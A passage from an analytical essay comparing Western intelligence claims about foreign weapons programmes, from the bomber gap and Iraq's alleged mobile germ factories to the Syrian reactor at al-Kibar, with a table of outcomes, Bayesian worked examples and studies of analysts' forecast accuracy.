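Inspectors had by then taken more than 100 biological samples around the country. The results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations, according to a UN report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Blix told the Council that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity.

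That spring American and allied troops found two trailers full of tanks and pipes. The CIA announced that they were probably germ factories, and Curveball recognised components in photographs of them. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Other parts of his story also proved false. The engineers he named as the trucks' designers had never heard of him. His former employer had fired him in 1995, the year the secret work supposedly began, and travel records showed he was abroad during the accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports that May. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

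### The inquiries and the question of pressure

The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991 and had no mobile biological weapons factories. It found that Saddam still hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, which supports the intelligence agencies' view of his intentions but not their claims about the weapons he had. The agencies were also right that his missiles exceeded UN range limits.

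Three other inquiries examined why the intelligence had been wrong. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments, and that removing the caveats had misrepresented those judgments to the public. The same month a British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that there were no longer grounds for believing Iraq had recently made biological agents. It also criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. In March 2005 the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, blamed poor collection, careless checking of sources and analysts who had begun to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

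The inquiries agreed about political pressure more than many critics expected. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. The WMD Commission wrote that analysts "universally asserted" that pressure had not altered their work. Butler found no sign that policy had skewed the British assessments. But several Democrats on the Senate committee objected that its report played down the pressure on analysts in the months before the war.

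The objection has some support in the inquiries' own evidence. The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but agreed that Iraq was restarting one, partly because of uranium reports that no other agency relied on much. Its representative denied any pressure, yet told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not restarting its programme. The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball wanted to raise his concerns about him. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, in a message the Senate committee later published. Nobody had ordered either man to change a judgment, but both cases suggest that officials saw little use in expressing doubt. An inquiry that asked analysts only whether anyone had made them change their conclusions could easily miss this.

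The inquiries also left much of the politicians' conduct unexamined. The WMD Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. The Senate committee postponed that question until after the 2004 election. In 2008 it found that many of the administration's statements about Iraq's weapons had matched the intelligence of the time but had often left out the doubts and disagreements.

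### In defence of the analysts

Iraq had given analysts good reason to disbelieve it, since it had hidden whole weapons programmes and then secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proof. Hussein Kamel said the weapons were gone, but his account contained too many errors to settle the matter. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to end the work, so even a well-placed spy might have reported that the weapons existed. Governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq still had some weapons. An analyst who said in 2002 that Iraq had disarmed would have been right, but would have had very little evidence.

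The WMD Commission accepted much of this defence. It blamed the analysts for treating their suspicion that Iraq had kept weapons as an established fact and for not saying how little evidence they had, but not for having the suspicion.

Iraq's denials were nearly worthless as evidence because, given its history of lying, it would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them. Inspections that found nothing were better evidence. Suppose an analyst was 80 percent sure that the trucks existed and thought that, if they did, each well-aimed inspection had a 50 percent chance of finding some sign of them. One inspection that found nothing should have lowered her confidence to 67 percent, and three should have lowered it to 33 percent. American analysts instead treated failed searches as support for their view. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless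 searches" by the earlier UN inspectors showed that the trucks were well hidden.

Iraq's past deceit also does not excuse analysts' mistakes about facts they could have established without trusting Iraqi officials. They could have measured the rocket tubes, checked the date on the Niger contract and taken the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf seriously.

### Powell and Stevenson

Before Powell spoke, commentators recalled Adlai Stevenson's presentation to the Security Council in October 1962. The table compares Stevenson's evidence with Powell's evidence for the mobile factories.

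| | Stevenson, 1962 | Powell, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What he showed | Aerial photographs of missile sites | Drawings based on an informant's description |
| How directly it bore on the claim | Showed the sites and equipment themselves | Showed what a germ factory on a truck might look like |
| Who could check it | Photo interpreters, and inspectors if Cuba had admitted them | The BND, which controlled access to the informant, and UN inspectors in Iraq |
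| How soon the truth emerged | The Soviet Union admitted it within three days | Inspectors found contrary evidence within three days; the CIA recalled the reports after fifteen months |
| How the accused state responded | Avoided the question, then removed the missiles | Denied the claim and let inspectors search |

Powell also showed photographs, but they were of bunkers and lorries, and none showed a mobile factory. He admitted that satellite pictures were "hard for me" to interpret, and most diplomats in 1962 could not have recognised a missile site either. Other experts could have studied Stevenson's photographs and reached their own conclusion, but no expert could have learned from Powell's drawings whether the mobile factories existed.

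Powell's drawings are better compared to Stevenson's 1961 photograph of the bomber with false Cuban markings. Powell and Stevenson both trusted what their government had told them. CIA officers knew the 1961 story was false, but most of those who vouched for Curveball in 2003 seem to have believed him.

Cuba had the missiles and kept inspectors out, while Iraq, which did not have the trucks, let inspectors in, though only under threat of war and with restrictions on interviews and, at first, on reconnaissance flights. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, had seven minutes to answer Powell's speech, which Aldouri timed at 90 minutes. In a letter two weeks later, Aldouri (2003) accused Powell of "fabrications" and "blatant lies". He was right that the truck story was a fabrication, but Iraq had denied having biological weapons just as firmly in the early 1990s, when it was lying.

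China, Russia and France still wanted a political settlement after hearing Powell (RFE/RL, 2003), and the Security Council never authorised the invasion. The Council already had inspectors in Iraq who could check the claims about the trucks, so its members did not need to decide whether Powell or Aldouri was telling the truth.

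## The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a place American officials called al-Kibar. For seven months neither Israel nor the United States would say publicly what it was. In April 2008 American officials announced that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and nearly ready to run. Many people doubted this because the same administration had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Inspectors confirmed in 2026 that it was a reactor.

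### What the photographs from inside added

By 2001 American analysts had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials, and older reports suggested the contacts had begun around 1997. In 2005 the analysts received signs of a joint project in Deir ez-Zor province. They found the building by searching satellite pictures of the region, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session with reporters.

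The satellite pictures could not show what the building was for. Its outside was already finished in the earliest good pictures, and analysts saw no large electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system like those they would expect at a reactor.

In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior at different stages of construction. Later press accounts say Israeli agents had copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. American officials would say only that they had "acquired" them.

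The photographs showed the building before workers added thin outer walls and a light roof, when its outline resembled that of the reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. The building contained a steel liner for a concrete reactor vessel and rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged much like those at Yongbyon. Analysts concluded that this was a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner can make plutonium without enriching fuel.

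To check that the photographs of the reactor were taken in Syria, analysts compared the doors, windows and holes in the walls with satellite pictures. In one case they traced a crawl space beside the reactor to a window with a ventilation duct in the photographs, then found the same duct coming out of the same window in the satellite pictures. This check did not require them to trust the photographer. Satellite pictures had contradicted Curveball's description of Djerf al-Naddaf, but here they matched the photographs taken on the ground.

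By early August 2007 workers had finished the outside of a pump house and pipeline to bring cooling water from the river. Analysts could see no other step needed before the reactor started, though they thought it would probably go through weeks or months of testing first.

### Four judgments and two decisions

The intelligence agencies gave President Bush four conclusions, with a separate level of confidence for each.

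| Conclusion | Confidence before the strike | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Photographs from inside, matched to satellite pictures |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of visits, purchases and contacts |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher afterwards | The design, a cargo shipment and North Korean nuclear officials in the region |
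| The plutonium was for weapons | Low | No other use seemed plausible |

The officials said they believed all four conclusions. They called their confidence in the last one "low" because they had little direct evidence for it, not because they thought it unlikely. They had reached it by elimination. The building had no power lines, so it was not for electricity, and it was poorly suited to research. They reasoned that Syria would have accepted the expense and political risk only to get a weapon. But plutonium can't be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant has separated it from the spent fuel, and they had found no such plant near al-Kibar and no work on a weapon design.

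One of the officials told reporters that distinguishing evidence from assessment was a lesson of "previous experience", presumably meaning the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

The distinction mattered when Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked the United States to bomb the reactor. In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalled replying that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. They believed it did, but would not say so with any confidence. His administration considered using diplomacy and a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or disable it permanently.

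Israel regarded any Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so it could act on the high-confidence conclusion without settling the reactor's purpose. Diplomacy would also have taken time, and bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. The American and Israeli governments agreed on the main facts, but Bush feared starting another war over weapons he could not prove existed, while Olmert feared letting a hostile neighbour obtain them. The American officials said that Israel neither asked for a "green light" nor received one.

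### Seven months of silence

The administration said it had kept quiet to prevent a war, because confirming the target might have made Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, feel obliged to retaliate. Assad himself played down the raid, telling the BBC a few weeks later that Israel had hit an unfinished building "related to the military" with nobody in it.

The administration briefed only 22 senior members of Congress in September and October 2007. Reyes (2008), who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, complained in *Statement by Chairman Reyes on Destruction of Syrian Nuclear Facility* that he had pressed for eight months to have the whole committee informed. Its members were supposed to oversee intelligence work.

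Meanwhile Syria was removing the evidence. Crews worked at night and under tarpaulins. They blew up what was left of the building on 10 October and had covered the site with earth by late October. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, received the American information only in April 2008, and criticised the delay and the bombing. Syria might well have refused an earlier visit, but a refusal would have been harder to explain while the ruins were still standing.

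The demolition produced some evidence. As the outer structure came down, satellite images showed the heavily reinforced parts that remained, including the reactor vessel and the heat exchanger rooms, in the same positions as in the photographs taken inside. If officials had, as they said, held those photographs since the spring, the match was a successful prediction, but outsiders had only the officials' word for the date.

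### The doubts of April 2008

Reporters at the briefing asked where the plutonium would have been separated and where the uranium fuel would have come from. The officials acknowledged that there was no reprocessing plant in the area, and one official agreed that the project made no sense without such a plant. They had nothing they could share about the fuel. The missing fuel was the best objection anyone raised, because a reactor weeks or months from starting should have had fuel somewhere.

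Another reporter pointed out that the design came from Calder Hall, a British reactor of the 1950s, and had long been available, so Syria might have copied it without North Korean help. This objection weakened the third conclusion but not the first. The officials published one photograph of a North Korean with a Syrian nuclear official, but it did little to answer the objection. The North Korean ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon, and the car behind the two men had Syrian number plates. But the picture was undated and, as Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) noted, apparently not taken at al-Kibar.

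The administration also had diplomatic reasons for disclosure. Its officials said openly that they hoped it would help in negotiations with North Korea and increase the pressure on Iran and Syria. Its written announcement was less careful than the briefing. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, which few readers would have taken to mean low confidence.

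After Iraq, it was sensible to ask for more evidence than a CIA video. The video's computer model of the reactor may have reminded viewers of Powell's drawings of germ trucks, although this model was based on photographs. Outsiders could also check a little for themselves. Commercial satellite pictures from before the raid showed the square building and what looked like a pumping station by the river, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026).

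Assad asked whether anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns, in open desert and in view of satellites (Associated Press (2008)). The lack of guns proved as little as the missiles around Rabta had, since air defences can draw attention to a secret site. The site was also not especially open, because it lay in a canyon behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below.

### One visit and a verdict of "very likely"

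Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that these came from Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable because the particles' composition did not match munitions.

Sceptics replied that the inspectors might have carried in a few particles on their clothes. They could also ask why a reactor that, according to the Americans, had never held fuel would have any uranium. These were fair objections to the particles as evidence on their own. More samples might have answered them, but Syria refused to allow a second visit or to open three other military sites that the agency wanted to see (Taipei Times, 2010).

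In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. That June its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency had used information from governments as well as its own samples, so its finding was only partly independent. But it had contradicted the United States over Iraq's aluminium tubes and the Niger papers, so its judgment was more convincing than an American agency's would have been.

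Israel officially admitted the raid in 2018 and said the target had been a reactor under construction. The admission confirmed who had bombed the site, which few people doubted by then, but added little independent evidence about what had been there.

### The uranium behind the walls

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, inspectors took samples at three other places allegedly connected with the reactor. They found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to an IAEA report of September 2025 described by The Jerusalem Post. Rebels had overthrown Assad in December 2024, and his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had promised the agency unrestricted access (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025)).

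The decisive evidence came from a site that Syria had never declared. Israel and the United States had been watching it for two years under the name Site 99. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes months of secret threats and diplomacy, in which the United States brokered a deal over the site. On 17 July 2026 the new Syrian government told the IAEA about the site and invited inspectors.

IAEA inspectors visited in August. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, saying they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, a Turkish newspaper report, lists 55 tonnes in 8,808 fuel rods and 18 tonnes of scrap and waste.

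The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 8,000 rods containing some 50 tonnes of uranium. The Syrian rods were therefore more than enough to fill a reactor of that size, and each weighed almost the same as a Yongbyon rod. This fits the American claim that al-Kibar resembled Yongbyon in size and design. It also strengthens the case for North Korean help without proving it.

Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. On 1 September the IAEA confirmed, in a confidential report seen by journalists, that Syria had been building a reactor there. Murphy (2026) adds that Syria had made the fuel itself, which answered the question reporters had asked in 2008. The absence of a reprocessing plant is only partly explained. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) notes that the IAEA report connects one of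 the other locations with "planned reprocessing activities", but this does not show that a plant was built.

The inspectors examined the uranium themselves, and 73 tonnes of it would have been hard to fake. The new government's word alone would not have been enough, because it wanted better relations with the West and had no reason to protect Assad. On 9 September the agency's board voted unanimously to end the inquiry and withdraw the 2011 finding, while asking for updates on the continuing excavation (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026)).

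The main American claim was therefore correct. The officials were also right that the reactor was almost finished, since Grossi said it needed only its fuel. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he had no mandate to investigate North Korea's alleged role, so that claim still rests mostly on American evidence. Grossi said the reactor's design was "very efficient" at making material for weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged". Even with the fuel as evidence, he was less sure of the reactor's purpose than that Syria had built one, as the American analysts had been in 2007.

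The bombing is part of the reason. If inspectors had entered the building in August 2007, they could have recognised a reactor almost at once, and if the project had continued, Syria's next steps might have shown what the plutonium was for. But Israel's bombs left much of the concrete core standing. Syria then blew up the core, buried it and kept inspectors away for most of the next 16 years. The fuel survived because Syria had hidden it elsewhere, and inspectors reached it only after Assad lost power.

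## What distinguished the claims that proved right from those that proved inflated

The ten episodes from the bomber gap to al-Kibar contain eleven main claims, because the American charges about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain belong to one episode but turned out differently. The last column of the table gives the number of years from each main claim to strong independent evidence, or a range if that evidence came in stages.

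| Claim | Kind | Main evidence | Independent corroboration | Recorded dissent | Claimant's interest | Outside access | Verdict | Years to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1955 | Forecast | Ten aircraft seen together; assumed production | None for the forecast | Yes, in footnotes | Air Force budget | None; some U-2 flights | Inflated | 3 |
| Missile gap, 1957 | Forecast | Test flights; assumed production | None for the forecast | Yes, in footnotes | Air Force budget; election campaigns | None; satellites from 1960 | Inflated | 4 |
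| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Existence | Aerial photographs | Agent, refugees, Soviet technical papers | None known about the photographs | Case for a blockade | Cuba refused inspectors | Vindicated | Under 1 |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1980 | Existence | Satellite pictures, intercepts, second-hand reports | Map of victims, wind records, autopsies | An outside adviser was sceptical | Cold War rivalry | None until 1992 | Vindicated; death toll inflated | 12–14 |
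| Yellow rain, 1981 | Existence | One leaf sample; refugees' testimony | Other laboratories found no toxin | Analysts opposed publication | Cold War rivalry | None to Laos; samples available | Toxin claim inflated; other chemicals unresolved | 3–6 |
| Rabta, 1988 | Existence | Satellite pictures, technicians, allied reports | Company papers, a trial, Libya's declaration | West Germany said it had no proof of a crime | Hostility to Gaddafi | Libya offered one visit | Vindicated; some output figures inflated | 2–15 |
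| Soviet biological programme, 1990 | Existence and size | Defectors | Site visits, Soviet papers, factory in Kazakhstan | None known | Good relations with Gorbachev, a reason to keep quiet | Limited visits from 1991 | Vindicated; earlier underestimated; stockpile unresolved | 2–5 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1990 | Forecast | Two known sites; seized parts | Customs seizures | Yes, for a later date | Case for war | Routine visits to declared buildings | Underestimated | Under 1 |
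| Iraqi biological programme, 1995 | Existence | Import records | A supplier; other governments' documents | None known | UNSCOM's task of finding weapons | Inspectors in the country | Vindicated | Under 1 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Existence | Past deceit, purchases, one defector | Only apparent | Yes, but weakened in public | Case for war | Inspectors from November 2002 | Inflated | 2 |
| Syrian reactor, 2008 | Existence | Photographs from inside and above | Uranium traces, later the fuel itself | None known; low confidence stated on purpose | Pressure on North Korea, Iran and Syria | One visit in 2008; more from 2024 | Vindicated | 18 |

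Eleven claims are too few for statistics, but one good counterexample among them can show that a factor does not by itself determine whether a claim proves right or inflated.

### Observation and inference

Observation and inference each produced both right and wrong claims. The correct claims about Cuba and Syria rested mainly on photographs of the missiles and the reactor, while the inflated bomber and missile forecasts relied on guesses about what Soviet factories would build. But UNSCOM's inspectors correctly inferred from purchases that Iraq had probably made biological agents, though they had never seen an Iraqi germ weapon. American officials had samples of the yellow spots from Southeast Asia and still misunderstood what they were.

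An inference is strong when it rules out the innocent explanations. UNSCOM used Iraq's own figures to show that the growth medium could not have been for hospitals. The Air Force analysts of 1955 did not rule out a small Soviet bomber programme, which would have explained the ten bombers seen in formation about as well as a large one.

Trade records can be less useful than they were to UNSCOM. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German nuclear estimates from the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority, a politics website, that estimates of programmes with many imports were typically less accurate. UNSCOM had an advantage because it could question the buyer and visit the sites.

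### Existence and quantity

The clearest pattern in the table is that claims about the past or present were right more often than forecasts. Six of the eight claims that something existed or had happened were right, and the two false ones were the Iraqi claims of 2002 and the toxin claim of 1981. All three forecasts were badly wrong in some respect, although British analysts came close on the date of a possible Iraqi bomb.

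Some numerical estimates were accurate. In September 1961, when American agencies had photographs of actual launch sites to extrapolate from, they correctly forecast Soviet missile numbers for mid-1963. Other estimates were too low rather than too high, as when officials badly undercounted the Soviet soldiers in Cuba.

Absurd figures are therefore not a good reason to reject a claim that a weapon or a leak was real. One American estimate of the deaths at Sverdlovsk was far too high, but the leak did happen. Proof that a weapon exists also does not make the figures right, as the exaggerated estimates of Rabta's output show.

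### Counting sources

Oleg Penkovsky, a single source, correctly called the missile gap a hoax in 1961. In 2002 the American agencies wrongly claimed that Iraq had mobile germ factories, citing "multiple sensitive sources". The West German intelligence service had many reports of a Libyan poison gas plant, but several put it in the wrong place.

The number of sources matters much less than whether they could have contradicted the claim. An airport's wind records could have shown that the wind at Sverdlovsk blew the wrong way. Satellite pictures of al-Kibar could have lacked the ventilation duct that appeared in the photographs from inside. But anyone who insisted on such evidence would sometimes have had to wait years for it. In 1980 outsiders had almost no independent support for the Sverdlovsk charge, which justified suspending judgment but did not show that the charge was false.

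Pasechnik and Curveball show why a blanket rule about defectors would fail. Both were technically trained men who came to Western Europe, and each described a secret germ weapons programme in convincing detail. A government that believed all such defectors would have accepted Curveball's false account, while dismissing them all would have meant losing Pasechnik, its best witness to the Soviet programme.

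British officials confirmed Pasechnik's identity, questioned him for months and let the Americans question him early on. American analysts relied on Curveball's reports for years without being able to question him. Inspectors found the equipment where Pasechnik had said it would be, but satellite photographs showed a wall across the route Curveball had described for his trucks. Analysts had those photographs two years before Powell spoke. Both accounts were technically plausible, but that was weak evidence because a competent engineer can invent a plausible factory.

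Direct questioning does not guarantee a clear answer either. UN inspectors met Hussein Kamel in person. He was largely right that Iraq had destroyed its weapons but wrong about its nerve agent work, which shows why a defector's claims need to be checked one at a time.

### Dissent, interest and access

The bomber and missile estimates were inflated despite plenty of dissent. Dissenters were not reliably right, either. The Army and Navy had the best missile forecast and the Air Force had the worst. In 2002 the State and Energy departments correctly doubted that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for centrifuges. But when the same two departments dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme in 1989, they thought a bomb was even further away than the other agencies did, and they were less accurate.

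A dissent is most useful when it gives a reason that others can check, as the Army's objection to the Bison forecast did in 1957. How officials handled the disagreement also matters. Officials hid which department doubted the tubes in the public paper on Iraq, but volunteered in the briefing on Syria that they had low confidence about the reactor's purpose.

Nearly every claimant had something to gain, so self-interest does little to distinguish true claims from false ones. McCone wanted to overthrow Castro and was right about the missiles. The Bush administration was wrong in 2003, when it wanted support for a war, and right in 2008, when it wanted leverage over North Korea. People who deny or minimise a threat can also have something to gain, as the American Army did when it competed with the Air Force for money. A listener should discount a bare assertion from someone who benefits from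 it, but an invoice or a photograph keeps most of its value as evidence if others can confirm it is genuine.

A state's willingness to admit inspectors was an unreliable sign of its innocence. It was broadly a good guide in Cuba, Syria and, in 2002, Iraq. But Laos and Vietnam kept out a United Nations team investigating yellow rain, Libya offered a visit to a real weapons plant, and Iraq accepted regular inspections at Tuwaitha while it worked on a bomb there. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how three countries' agencies judged India and Argentina, adds a case from Argentina. An American attaché saw something suspicious in satellite imagery and asked for an inspection. A former Argentine official recalled that his side "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged."

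Access helps much more when inspectors can choose where to go and can return. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. Smithson argues that UNSCOM's success refutes the common view that inspections cannot find biological weapons. UNSCOM's success does show that they can, but UNSCOM could use economic sanctions to pressure Iraq, and few other inspectors have had such leverage.

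### How far a claim should move a listener

None of these factors settles a case, but each can change how likely a claim is to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign state has a secret weapons plant. Her government then announces that the plant exists but withholds the evidence. She judges that her government would say this 90 percent of the time if the plant existed and 40 percent of the time if it did not. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a real plant, and the government would announce 18 of those. It would also announce a plant in 32 of the 80 situations where there was none. Only 18 of the 50 announcements would be true, so her belief should rise from 20 to 36 percent:

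0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.36

Suppose independent inspectors take samples near the site. They would find suspicious traces 80 percent of the time if the plant existed and 10 percent of the time if it did not, so a positive result is eight times as likely if the claim is true. Her belief should rise to about 82 percent if they find traces and fall to about 11 percent if they find nothing.

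Suppose instead that a second minister repeats the announcement, using the same intelligence file. He adds no evidence, so her belief should stay at 36 percent. If she mistakes him for an independent source as reliable as the first, her belief will rise to 56 percent, and to 74 percent if she makes the same mistake about a third minister. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball, which made it easy to mistake one source for many.

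The most important number in the example is the 40 percent chance that the government would announce a plant if none existed, and outsiders usually know little about that chance. If it were 10 percent, the same announcement would raise her belief to 69 percent. If the government would announce a plant 90 percent of the time whether or not one existed, her belief should stay at 20 percent. A claimant's interest matters mainly because it affects the chance of a false announcement.

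### How accurate intelligence judgments are

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) graded 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later coded what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to something that happened or below 50 percent to something that didn't.

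They were also too cautious. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if, for example, they had raised every 75 percent to 90 percent. They were more overcautious on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined a larger set and again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident, based on the 2,013 that could be scored.

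These results are limited evidence about claims of secret weapons. A typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Anyone can later check whether such a war began, but a secret weapons factory may never be found. The 2014 study also left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, about one in five, though roughly adjusting for them changed the score only modestly.

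Friedman (2025) found nearly the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgments. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. About two-thirds of those he scored would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question.

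Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement the survey presented. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to two such opposite questions should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 pairs the sum averaged 110 percent. An analyst who asks only whether the aluminium tubes could be for centrifuges is therefore more likely to say yes than one who also has to judge the chance that they are for rockets. A two-minute briefing on earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' scores.

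The two sets of results probably differ because they measured different things. The officials Friedman surveyed answered from intuition, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own specialities, consulted other experts and had to defend their work to a manager. A reviewed estimate therefore deserves more trust than an official's first impression, but a minister's speech based on that estimate can lose some of its reliability.

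Studies of nuclear estimates disagree even more sharply. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of work by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy-related reasons. Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010), a magazine article about Montgomery's research, puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16. Bollfrass, however, calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found close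 to 80 percent of the testable ones correct.

The researchers probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery and Mount judged whole programmes, and only in states that had apparently wanted a bomb. A researcher who counts individual estimates can also give credit for routine correct judgments, such as that a country has not decided to build a weapon.

Whether a claim looks inflated also depends on when it is judged. According to Koch, North Korea was one of the nine overestimated countries, and Montgomery thought the American claim that it had a developed uranium enrichment programme was dubious. Later in 2010, Siegfried Hecker saw the enrichment hall at Yongbyon. His visit does not prove that the programme was as advanced in 2002 as Washington had said, but it makes the claim much more plausible.

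### Why the errors happen

Scholars of intelligence failures disagree about the main source of error. The political scientist Robert Jervis emphasised ordinary reasoning and did not think political pressure was the main cause. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), his review of the official inquiries into Iraq, he argued that it was plausible in 2002 to believe that Iraq had weapons. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

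In his 1978 essay *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts put more of the blame on the leaders who use intelligence. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe. He thought some failures were therefore inevitable, and that reforms meant to prevent one kind of error often encouraged another.

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Chaim Kaufmann, 2004) argues that false claims about Iraq survived public debate because the White House could choose which intelligence to release and had more authority on foreign policy than its critics. The press and the political opposition did little to correct the claims, partly because of fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

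These accounts can all be true of the same case, because an analyst can be mistaken while a leader wants to believe him and the public cannot check either of them. Kaufmann's explanation fits yellow rain well, since a State Department official overruled the analysts who opposed publication. But Kennedy also controlled what the public learned about Cuba, and his claim was true. Control over secrets therefore better explains how a false claim can spread than why it was false.

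The sharpest disagreement is about pressure on the analysts. Rovner (2012), a scholar of intelligence and policy, blames the errors over Iraq on a "complete collapse" in relations between the agencies and policymakers, and gives political pressure a central role. Governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had some weapons, which supports Jervis over Rovner on where that belief came from. Rovner has a stronger case about the agencies' growing certainty. Their statements about the mobile factories became much firmer between 2000 and 2002, although the main source had not changed. But the attacks of September 2001 came in between, and the agencies' fear of missing another threat could have had a similar effect without any pressure.

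### Correcting too far

FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes how critics blamed American intelligence for failing to warn of the 2001 attacks and then for exaggerating the danger from Iraq. Mandel and Barnes use the term "accountability ping-pong" for this kind of pressure, which makes agencies blamed for one mistake more willing to make the opposite one. The missile forecasts look like an example, since they were far too high in the 1950s and too low in the 1960s. So does Iraq, where analysts missed most of a real nuclear programme in 1990 and in 2002 wrongly judged that it had been revived. But the order of the errors does not prove that the first caused the second in either case.

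India provides somewhat closer evidence. In 1969 British intelligence told ministers to expect six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, but added that India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. India exploded a device underground in May 1974 without any such warning. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that after the test, Western estimates overstated India's eagerness for nuclear weapons. It attributes this partly to analysts compensating for the missed test and partly to their assuming that one test would lead straight to an arsenal. India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

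Analysts may also lean towards high estimates even before anyone has blamed them for a low one. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of its work on the Soviet Union, says that they sometimes hedged towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster. Such hedging may be sensible for a general planning a defence, but it makes a warning less informative. Suppose that after missing a real threat, the legislator's government becomes so nervous that it announces a plant 99 percent of the time when one exists and 70 percent of the time when none does. Its announcement should now raise her belief that there is a plant only from 20 to 26 percent.

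Agencies can learn from a mistake without overcorrecting. Miller found that American assessments of nuclear intentions were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and he attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. After the Iraq war, the agencies gave separate confidence levels for their claims about Syria, which made their evidence easier to judge, and they still made a firm claim about the reactor.

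### The trouble with famous cases

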